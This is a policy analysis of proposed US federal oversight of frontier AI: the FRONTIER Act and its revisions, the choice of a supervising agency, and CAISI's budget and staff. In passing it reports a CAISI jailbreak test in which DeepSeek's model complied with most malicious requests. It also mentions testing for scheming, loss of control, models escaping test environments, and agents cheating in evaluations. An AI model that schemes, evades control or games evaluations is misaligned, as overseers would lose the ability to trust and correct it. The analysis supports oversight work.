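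The trigger is less clear than the timetable. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that any model carrying such a risk today meets the trigger, though a company would answer that "imminent" has to mean something more.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies fix weaknesses early, before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's text supports this criticism. After an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, but the bill doesn't clearly require any corrective action. The Under Secretary can order another assessment but not a repair. If the weakness also violated the company's own framework,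 the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the framework. Otherwise, the bill provides few tools stronger than a written recommendation but short of an emergency order.

A power to stop models has some outside support. Lau and colleagues reported that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap that includes government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

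### From the June draft to a separate bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. They argued in an accompanying op-ed that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft gave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already worked voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted. CAISI would have received incident reports and licensed the IVOs. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, it would also have had $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, fees from large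 developers and IVOs, and permission to pay technical experts above the standard federal pay scale.

Most of the early argument was about preemption rather than administration. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI development. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO were among those that scrutinized its preemption clause. It also reports that Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year block, according to *White House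 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Others, including a safety group cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By 9 June, Trahan was telling reporters that the framework was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

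The draft was also too broad to move quickly. As one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so splitting it up made sense. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to a congressional press release carried by Capitol Releases, seven weeks of feedback had narrowed the preemption clause and sharpened the auditing and reporting provisions.

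The changes to how the standard would be administered were at least as large. A new Under Secretary replaced CAISI, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention. The Act also omits the draft's $100 million a year, special hiring powers and whistleblower protections, though the companion bills may include some of them. The sponsors gave no reason for the new office when they introduced the bill. Companies might be warier of CAISI's voluntary testing if CAISI also collected mandatory reports, which would be one argument for separating the two. But the bill doesn't explain how the Under Secretary would get the technical help that CAISI's staff could have provided.

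In other respects the bill is stronger than the draft. It includes the emergency orders, which don't appear in the draft's summary, and sets a much shorter deadline for incident reports. It also replaces the draft's single tier of large developers, defined by revenue above $500 million, with two tiers based mainly on spending. But only the upper tier must hire an IVO, whereas the draft required every large developer to hire one.

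The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's but drops the time limit. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the draft would have covered California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Act's clause covers only disclosure, outside checking and incident reporting connected with catastrophic risk, so it would probably leave that law alone. Utah State Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who wants his state to require safety plans and incident reports, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to preemption with no time limit.

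Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. But the bill mostly leaves open who pays for the office and how much it can demand, and that agreement might not last once those questions are decided.

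### Trahan's November rewrite

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Politico reported three main changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would displace only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one, and it would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop further AI with few people involved, and to have it audited.

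The summary calls the first change "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. The answer could be hard to work out. Illinois has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as the original federal bill and requires developers to notify the state Attorney General directly, but it defines an incident more narrowly. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down a useful Illinois requirement along with a weak definition, while a clause-by-clause comparison could leave developers with a mixture of federal and state rules.

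Industry would get less certainty from a floor than from the original clause. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on 1 December for a harmonized national approach, Keith reported. Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the same panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. A floor is much closer to Butler's position. It also gives Congress a practical incentive to write a strong federal law, because fewer state laws would exceed it.

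The audit requirements for recursive self-improvement would add to the Under Secretary's work. The original bill already covers internal use in general, through developers' summaries and the IVOs' assessments. An audit specific to self-improvement would require someone to judge how much of a company's research its AI systems do and whether people can still supervise that research. A new office would have to find people with the expertise to make those judgments.

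Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December. In September he had hoped that a package combining the various AI bills would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the end of November Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act and had not released the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the new Congress, Democrats will have a large enough House majority to pass a reintroduced version alone. But they will have only 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto the bill. Trahan's version is therefore unlikely to become law without some Republican votes.

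## Which federal body should be in charge?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a new office in the Commerce Department to run the disclosure standard. Other members of Congress prefer the Energy Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, or a new agency. The choice would matter even if the disclosure rules were identical, because an intelligence agency and a consumer protection agency look for different problems and have different ways to pressure companies.

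Five criteria help compare the candidates: existing legal authority, technical skill, access to classified information about threats, experience enforcing rules against companies, and independence from both the industry and the White House. Congress can supply legal authority with a single statute, so existing authority matters mainly for what a body could do before a law passes. Skill and experience take years to build, so a body that lacks them now will probably still lack them when the first reports arrive.

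### CAISI or a new under secretary

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious candidate on technical grounds. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and standards that industry adopts voluntarily. CAISI tests AI models with their developers' consent. Because it can't fine anybody, a company's engineers can tell it about a weakness without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

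Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee next year, would build on this model. His SAFE AI Act would set up a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). (Crowell & Moring is a law firm that advises companies, as are most of the firms that publish summaries of these bills.)

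The main objection to CAISI is that it relies entirely on voluntary cooperation, so a developer that dislikes a finding can stop sending it models. But if CAISI could punish developers, they might be less candid with it, and their candor is what makes it useful. Warner's ban on bypass software would also need an enforcer, and NIST has never been an enforcement agency.

CAISI's position is insecure too. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would put the office into law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). The bill's text would have the Secretary of Commerce set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). Putting the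 center in statute would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself give it the power to make companies answer questions.

The case for a separate under secretary is that one official would run and enforce the standard and have no other duties. CAISI could continue testing under voluntary agreements while the under secretary collected the mandatory reports. The under secretary would also work in the same department as NIST's scientists and the government's export control investigators, and could call on both for help.

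The objection is that the new office would start with almost nothing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office only in one line of its definitions. Its author doubts that a new office would do better than CAISI and expects it to be "unprepared" and "underpowered". This criticism seems right for the bill as introduced, although Congress could fix most of these problems with a page of text and an appropriation.

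OpenAI has an interest in this design. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were supporting provisions of the FRONTIER Act in September. A company can sincerely want federal rules and still prefer the version that displaces state laws and leaves most of the checking to private firms.

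### Can the Secretary fill the post without the Senate?

According to the LessWrong post, the President appoints all of Commerce's existing under secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce alone appoint this one. The post suggests that this may be a leftover from the June draft, in which the Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director. The sponsors may have changed the title without changing the method of appointment.

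Whether the Secretary of Commerce can constitutionally appoint the Under Secretary depends on how closely the Under Secretary is supervised. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President to nominate "principal" officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers alone. The Secretary heads a department, so the bill is valid on this point if the Under Secretary is supervised closely enough to be an inferior officer.

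Whether an official is an inferior officer, who can be appointed without Senate confirmation, depends more on supervision than on title. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court described inferior officers as those whose work is directed and supervised at some level by Senate-confirmed officials. It applied that test strictly in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), holding that patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce had too much power for inferior officers because no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), by contrast, the Court upheld the Secretary of Health and Human Services' appointment of a panel whose recommendations determine which preventive services health insurers must cover for free, because the Secretary could remove its members at will and block a recommendation before it took effect.

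The Under Secretary looks more like the panel than like the patent judges. The U.S. House text doesn't protect the official from removal, and whoever appoints an officer can normally dismiss them. Only the Secretary could issue emergency orders. But the bill assigns the rules and licensing decisions to the Under Secretary by name and doesn't mention review by the Secretary. An outside assessor refused a license could argue, as in *Arthrex*, that nobody above the Under Secretary could reverse the refusal.

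A court would probably find that the Secretary's general authority over the department was enough. If it did not, a company could ask the court to throw out rules that the whole regime depends on. One sentence giving the Secretary power to review the Under Secretary's decisions would remove most of this risk.

Senate confirmation would remove the remaining legal risk to the appointment, and senators could question the nominee in public about ties to the industry. But confirmation could take months, and the bill allows only 180 days to write the main rules. Under the sponsors' approach, firmer control by the Secretary would make the Under Secretary's appointment safer in court but would also make the Under Secretary less likely to resist the Secretary.

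### Export controls and what happened in June

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of Commerce with the most enforcement experience. It licenses exports of sensitive technology, employs investigators, and keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies may not freely supply. It has also come closest to running a federal disclosure rule for frontier AI. In September 2024 it proposed requiring developers to report regularly on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the rule before the rule took effect.

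BIS's knowledge of chips would help find developers that have crossed the threshold without reporting it, which a disclosure regime can't easily do by itself. Records of large chip sales or cloud rentals could point to such developers. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 Congress would have given a single Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing.

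Export controls might extend to public access to AI models. In June 2026 the administration imposed controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

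The episode shows one advantage and two drawbacks of putting BIS in charge. The government could act within days, without a new law. But Congress wrote the export control statutes to govern what leaves the country, and using them to decide whether Americans may use an American model goes well beyond that purpose. The statutes also don't require companies to disclose safety information to the public, so a company could fully comply with an export order without telling its customers why the government thought its model was dangerous.

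Commerce's ability to withstand pressure is also in doubt. Lau and colleagues reported the New York Times's finding that Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents who had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said it had followed proper procedure, and in November the department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Nobody has shown that they did, but the concern applies to every option inside the department, since CAISI, BIS and the proposed Under Secretary all answer to the Secretary.

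### Anthropic's version: Commerce and a judge

Anthropic's own draft bill, which it has shared with members of Congress, would also put the Commerce Department in charge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the department, and outside evaluators registered with it would regularly review each covered company. The draft is based on a framework Anthropic published in June, which covers developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore be covered because of its research budget, but it would not meet the FRONTIER Act's two-part test for large developers.

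The two bills differ most in how the government could stop a model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could soon help someone attack a power grid. Under both bills, the evaluator must alert Commerce within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then order the company to stop, and the company would have to obey while it contested the order. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The draft would also bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model.

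A judge offers protection against an order that a president wants for political reasons or that a competitor has lobbied for. Federal courts can also move quickly, sometimes issuing temporary orders within a day. But the department would have to prove a prediction about an unfamiliar technology, perhaps with classified evidence, before it could stop anything. The draft's trigger is also narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. It covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons.

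Anthropic's draft bill would regulate Anthropic along with other companies, and it would seem to require a judge's approval for a restriction like the one Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's stake in the bill doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the company has been through such an order, so it knows things about it that a congressional aide doesn't. But members of Congress should hear the argument for a judge from somebody with less at stake. Baker Botts describes the text as an early, private draft, so the details may change.

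### What the FTC can and can't punish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against a false safety claim under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. For more than 25 years it has used this authority against companies that break the promises in their privacy policies, and a frontier AI framework is a similar kind of promise.

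If a developer's website promised that outside experts test every model before release, and the company then released a model that no outsider had tested, the FTC could investigate and bring a case. Its lawyers can also sue in the commission's own name, although for civil penalties they must first give the Justice Department 45 days to take the case. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could not investigate, bring a case or sue.

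The FTC's largest weakness is that it usually can't fine a company for a first offense under Section 5. It can get an order telling the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid no fine when it settled the FTC's charges over broken privacy promises in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. A frontier developer could do serious damage with a single misleading statement about one model. The Supreme Court weakened the FTC further in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which held that the commission can't recover money for consumers under the provision it had mainly used to do so.

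Congress could let the FTC seek a fine for a company's first violation of the disclosure law by treating any such violation as a violation of an FTC rule, as Congress did for children's online privacy.

A second limit, which is harder to fix, is that deception law concerns what companies tell their customers. If a developer published nothing about a stolen model, or lied about it in a confidential report to another agency, the FTC might have no deceptive claim to challenge. The FTC also has few people who could judge whether an AI agent can switch off its own monitoring, and it has little reason to see intelligence about foreign hackers.

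On 30 September, however, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). FTC investigations are normally confidential and can close without any public finding, so this one may produce a lawsuit or no public result.

### Can any agency still be independent?

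Congress designed the FTC to withstand presidential pressure. It has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and the FTC Act let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

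On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump had acted lawfully in dismissing an FTC commissioner, so a president may now dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Court had upheld the limit on removing them in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which was the legal basis for independent agencies for nearly 90 years. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), all that remains of that decision is an exception for a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the Court as writing that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power". The Federal Reserve kept its independence, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*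 explains, but an AI regulator would struggle to argue that it resembles a central bank.

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches.

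The strongest reason for a new agency is that it could hire people for this one purpose and wouldn't also have to promote American exports or run spy satellites. But if it wrote binding rules, licensed auditors or fined companies, it would exercise executive power, and the President could fire its leaders. Congress might be able to protect board members from being fired if the board only investigated incidents and published findings, but the courts would have to decide that.

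After *Slaughter*, Congress can still protect the agency by requiring Senate confirmation and technical qualifications, funding it with fees instead of yearly appropriations, and setting duties that a new head can't legally ignore. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute's website, compares two accident investigators to show why a statute matters. (The institute is preparing comments on the FRONTIER Act for the bill's sponsors.) Congress wrote the National Transportation Safety Board into law, and it has lasted about sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated a major breach of Microsoft's email systems, rested only on an executive order. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks.

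A more practical objection is that a new agency would take time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open after Congress created it in 2010, even though it inherited staff and powers from existing regulators. An AI agency would inherit very little. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the most advanced AI work in the meantime, which reduces the danger of waiting but makes the bill much harder to pass. The pause would also give the industry a strong reason to want an agency to open quickly, even a weak one.

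### Three security agencies

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.), would put the Energy Department in charge. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would start a mandatory, partly classified testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update reported that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and face steep daily fines for violations. The department would look for threats such as loss of control, use by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior", and draft a plan for permanent federal oversight.

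The Department of Energy's national laboratories design nuclear weapons and study dangerous pathogens, and many of their scientists already hold clearances. They could test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon without teaching the testers anything they aren't allowed to know. Neither the FTC nor a new agency could match this for years. But the department also buys AI systems and works with AI companies on research, so it would be regulating its own partners. It has little experience policing software companies, and the public wouldn't see the results of a classified test. Under a disclosure law, someone would still have to compare what a company publishes with what the test found.

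The National Security Agency (NSA) knows more than any other candidate about foreign hackers and how they might use or steal a model. Trump's June executive order already has it decide which models are "covered". But the order is voluntary, and industry had a good deal of influence over it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump postponed a nearly identical order in May after objections from figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a tech investor and former White House AI czar. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the final text also gives companies significant influence over which models are covered. Sacks said he understood the order to apply only to models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability.

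Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would make the NSA's role compulsory. Commerce would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would examine each covered model before release and after substantial modifications. It would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, MeriTalk reported. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

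The division of labor makes sense, because each body would do something close to its existing work. The deadline also protects companies from an indefinite delay. But if the NSA had too few examiners to meet it, companies could release models without a finished review, and reviews would be weakest in the months with the most new models. The agency also has a conflict of interest, since it breaks into foreign computer systems and might want to keep a model's most useful hacking skills secret. And because it works in secret, citizens would have to trust its conclusions without being able to check them.

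Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the power grid, hospitals and water systems, so it would be among the first to see the damage from an AI-run attack. It also has regional staff who know the operators of those systems.

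But its dealings with private companies are mostly voluntary, and it would have to learn how to regulate while also learning about frontier models. It is also struggling to keep staff. MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for it in fiscal 2027, including more than $60 million to hire for critical positions. As Crowell & Moring describes it, Lieu's power applies once a system has caused an incident, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whether last month's safety report was honest.

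### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has meanwhile created its own body, the "Super Intelligence Force." In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The Force's exact duties are unclear. A president can use such a body to coordinate agencies, bring companies to the White House and recommend policy, but can't give it powers that Congress hasn't given the executive branch.

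The Force can therefore ask a developer for an incident report but can't fine the company for refusing. It can also urge Commerce to use export controls or ask agencies to change the terms of their AI contracts, because those powers already exist in law. Clayton's other job gives him excellent access to intelligence but no authority to license auditors or sue a company for lying to the public. The President can dismiss him or dissolve the Force at any time.

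On 14 October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Sens. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had urged the administration to go further and mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. They also want agencies to test more rigorously for models that escape their test environments. Agencies could do much of that testing now with companies that agree to it. Imposing general duties on every frontier developer would require an act of Congress, which the two senators could influence more than Clayton can.

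### How the candidates compare

The work should probably be split, because the bodies that best understand the threats have mostly never regulated a company, and the experienced enforcers know less about frontier models. Commerce is probably the least bad choice to handle the rules and the reports, because it can draw on NIST's testers and BIS's investigators, and an office there could open sooner than a new agency. That office's leader should be Senate-confirmed. The NSA could run classified tests, as Gottheimer and Lawler propose, and so could the Energy Department's laboratories. The FTC could pursue false public claims, with the power to seek fines for a first offense.

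If responsibility is split, each office may assume another is dealing with a problem, which is already a weakness in California. A federal law could reduce this risk by requiring Commerce to refer suspected violations within a fixed time and the testers to tell Commerce when a company's public report contradicts their results. The split would also leave Commerce dependent on the White House. If that is the main worry, Congress would do better to let states and courts act separately than to search for an agency that a president can't control.

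Politics may determine which agency is chosen before any of these considerations do. The choice of agency affects which congressional committees oversee it, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of another proposal in November. The outline leaves room to negotiate an agency's powers, and the new Congress will start with several competing designs.

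The ratings below are rough judgments of each body as it stands in December 2026.

| Body | Legal authority now | Technical skill | Classified access | Enforcement experience | Independence | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in NIST | Voluntary testing only | Strong on testing models | Some | None | Relies on companies' cooperation | Warner's SAFE AI Act |
| New Commerce under secretary | None | None yet | None yet | None | Secretary could dismiss | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft also uses Commerce |
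| Bureau of Industry and Security | Strong over exports, disputed over domestic use | Better on chips than models | Good | Strong | Under the Secretary; heavy industry lobbying | None; the administration used export controls in June 2026 |
| FTC | False claims to consumers, usually with no first-offense fine | Limited | Little | Strong | President can dismiss commissioners | None of the bills compared here |
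| Energy Department | Testing by agreement | Strong on weapons risks | Strong | Limited | Also a customer and partner of AI companies | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
| NSA | Decides which models a voluntary order covers | Strong on cyber risks | Strongest | Very little | Secret, and under presidential control | Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, with Commerce |
| Homeland Security | Mostly voluntary for AI | Good on cyber defense | Good | Some, but little with AI | Under presidential control | Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act |
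| New independent agency | None | None yet | None yet | None | President could dismiss leaders; fees could protect its budget | Sanders and Casar's bill; El-Sayed's framework |

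## Does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation have the staff and money?

CAISI has skilled AI testers but not enough people or money to run a disclosure standard. Congress gives it about $10 million a year. Lawmakers have discussed raising that to $20 million or $100 million, but neither increase has become law. The new under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, so CAISI's experience is a good guide to how hard that office would be to staff.

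### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the office within NIST in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST still uses "CAISI" for some of its work. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* pointed out that Congress has never passed a law establishing the center. A Commerce secretary could therefore close it about as easily as rename it.

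The center's purpose has also changed. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center is supposed to be the industry's main contact in Washington as well. Staff hired for that work would have to adjust to a very different relationship with companies if they also had to gather evidence of violations.

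The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. The White House acted after learning this, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and he was still doing both jobs in November.

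Other employees have left too, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

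### What Congress has paid and what it has only discussed

An agency can spend only what Congress appropriates. An authorization is a separate law that sets how much Congress may appropriate later, and Congress often appropriates less.

CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call describes the 2026 amount as "up to" $10 million, so the center could get less. The center also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which is a poor way to pay for permanent staff because it is spread over only two years. The loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, by Transformer's count.

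Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he gave no figure in the exchange FedScoop reported.

H.R. 9363, the bill that would write CAISI into law, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough. Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment in committee to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Transformer's sources said instead that a House rule barred the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that lawmakers dropped the larger figure before formally proposing it. The ceiling would explain why the amount stayed at $20 million even though the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat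 both wanted more.

The $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029 comes from the June draft of the Great American AI Act. H.R. 9363, which contains the draft's CAISI provisions, had not reached the House floor by mid-September. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI legislation through the House before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9363 by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, appropriators could keep the center at $10 million.

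NIST's page on the center gives neither a headcount nor a computing budget. If an AI specialist costs the government $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, $10 million would pay for at most about 33 people, with nothing left for computing. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams as of April 2026, so each would have five or six members even if the center had no managers.

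### How the UK compares

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does similar testing with far more money. The AP puts CAISI's yearly allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer, which counts the loan, reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

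The extra money seems to produce results. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, even though both companies are American. CAISI may have reported problems privately that the companies chose not to mention.

The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has more influence than CAISI, partly because it works closely with other parts of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI has respected experts too, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the administration forced the company to withdraw it in June, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision,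 a problem that more money wouldn't fix.

### What the center has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the center's first voluntary testing agreements in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements later. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of those three agreements from its website without explanation. The agreements may still be in force, but outsiders can't easily check what they allow.

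In its early work, the center and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. For a September 2025 evaluation, the center worked alone to compare models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tried a common "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Given the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A regulator would need to run tests like these to check whether a developer's transparency report is accurate.

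In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt was partial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The center has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and NIST has announced its guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In October the data company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks developed in partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Studies of Chinese models and general advice are useful, but they don't help the public judge the American models that a disclosure law would mostly cover.

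The center leads only unclassified evaluations, though it works with the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on testing methods. It also writes voluntary guidelines and looks for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models.

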